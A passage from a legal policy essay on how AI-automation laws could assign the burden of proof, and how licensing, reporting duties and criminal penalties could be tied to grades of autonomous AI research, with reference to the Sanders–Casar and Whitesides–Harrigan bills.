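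No matter who classifies a project, the burden of proof determines which side loses when there is doubt. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. Under Clauses A and B the level is an element, so the defence might need only one credible expert who graded the project lower. Under Clause C the prosecution would have to prove that no person approved the training run, which the approval log would usually show. Any approval, even a thoughtless one, would be a complete defence.

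Legislatures can shift some of this burden of proof to defendants. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed the state to make a murder defendant prove a mitigating excuse, as long as the prosecution proved the elements of the crime. Congress could make it an offence to let agents start a large training run, with a defence for laboratories that could prove a person had really reviewed the request. That would encourage good records, but it could also convict a conscientious manager who kept poor notes, which is harsh when the standard is as loose as "really reviewed".

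Licensing puts the burden of proof on the laboratory, because an applicant normally has to show that it qualifies. The bill from Sanders and Casar would require federal approval before advanced AI systems are deployed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The burden matters because the laboratory holds nearly all the evidence, so missing records weaken its licence application, whereas in a prosecution they weaken the case against it.

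### Reporting duties and penalties

A duty to report can use a rough scale and loose wording because mistakes do little harm. If a laboratory reports a project at AL4 that a stricter reader would put at AL3, the regulator has one more form to read. The bill from Whitesides and Harrigan would direct a federal testing centre to track trends in AI systems' ability to do AI research autonomously, according to MeriTalk. *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan, 2026) refers to research "with limited human involvement". It would be unfair to imprison someone for misjudging what counts as "limited", but a statistician can work with the phrase if its meaning doesn't change from year to year.

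Clause C therefore sets its reporting trigger at AL4 and attaches no ban to it. The trigger would work better if companies also had to report facts that don't depend on a grade, such as who approved each large training run and how much compute AI agents could use without asking. A regulator can prove that a company lied about those facts, whereas a low grade may be only an opinion.

Companies would be more candid if rivals couldn't read the reports. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates, and list AI's part in high-stakes decisions among the promising subjects. Aggregates alone would hide closed loops, so the regulator would need each company's own figures even if it published only totals. Chan and colleagues also warn that many such measures record automation that has already happened. A drafter could partly address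 this by requiring a report before AI takes over a new task, but automation is often gradual, and the laboratory may not notice when it happens.

That gradual change is a serious objection to basing criminal penalties on a level. The prison terms in the Sanders–Casar bill would also apply to anyone who attempts to circumvent its prohibitions, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". A press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But someone who builds a bomb knows what she is building, whereas a manager whose agents improve from one month to the next may go from AL3 to AL4 without changing her instructions, because she needs to correct the agents less often.

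The reference to circumvention would help against the nominal approver and the split project, which are evasive only because of their purpose. The prosecution would have to prove that purpose. An email in which an engineer proposed the "approve all" button as a way around the law would prove it, but laboratories would soon learn not to write such emails, and the button also has innocent uses.

Licensing falls between reporting and punishment. A wrong grade can set a laboratory back by months, so the regulator should have to explain the grade and the laboratory should be able to appeal. The regulator could license a project at AL4 on condition that the agents use no more than a fixed amount of computing without approval, a quantity that Pistillo and colleagues already want companies to report. If the project later turned out to be closer to AL5, the regulator could lower the limit. A laboratory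 that exceeded the limit would face a penalty, and the prosecutor would have to prove how much computing the agents used rather than the project's level of automation.
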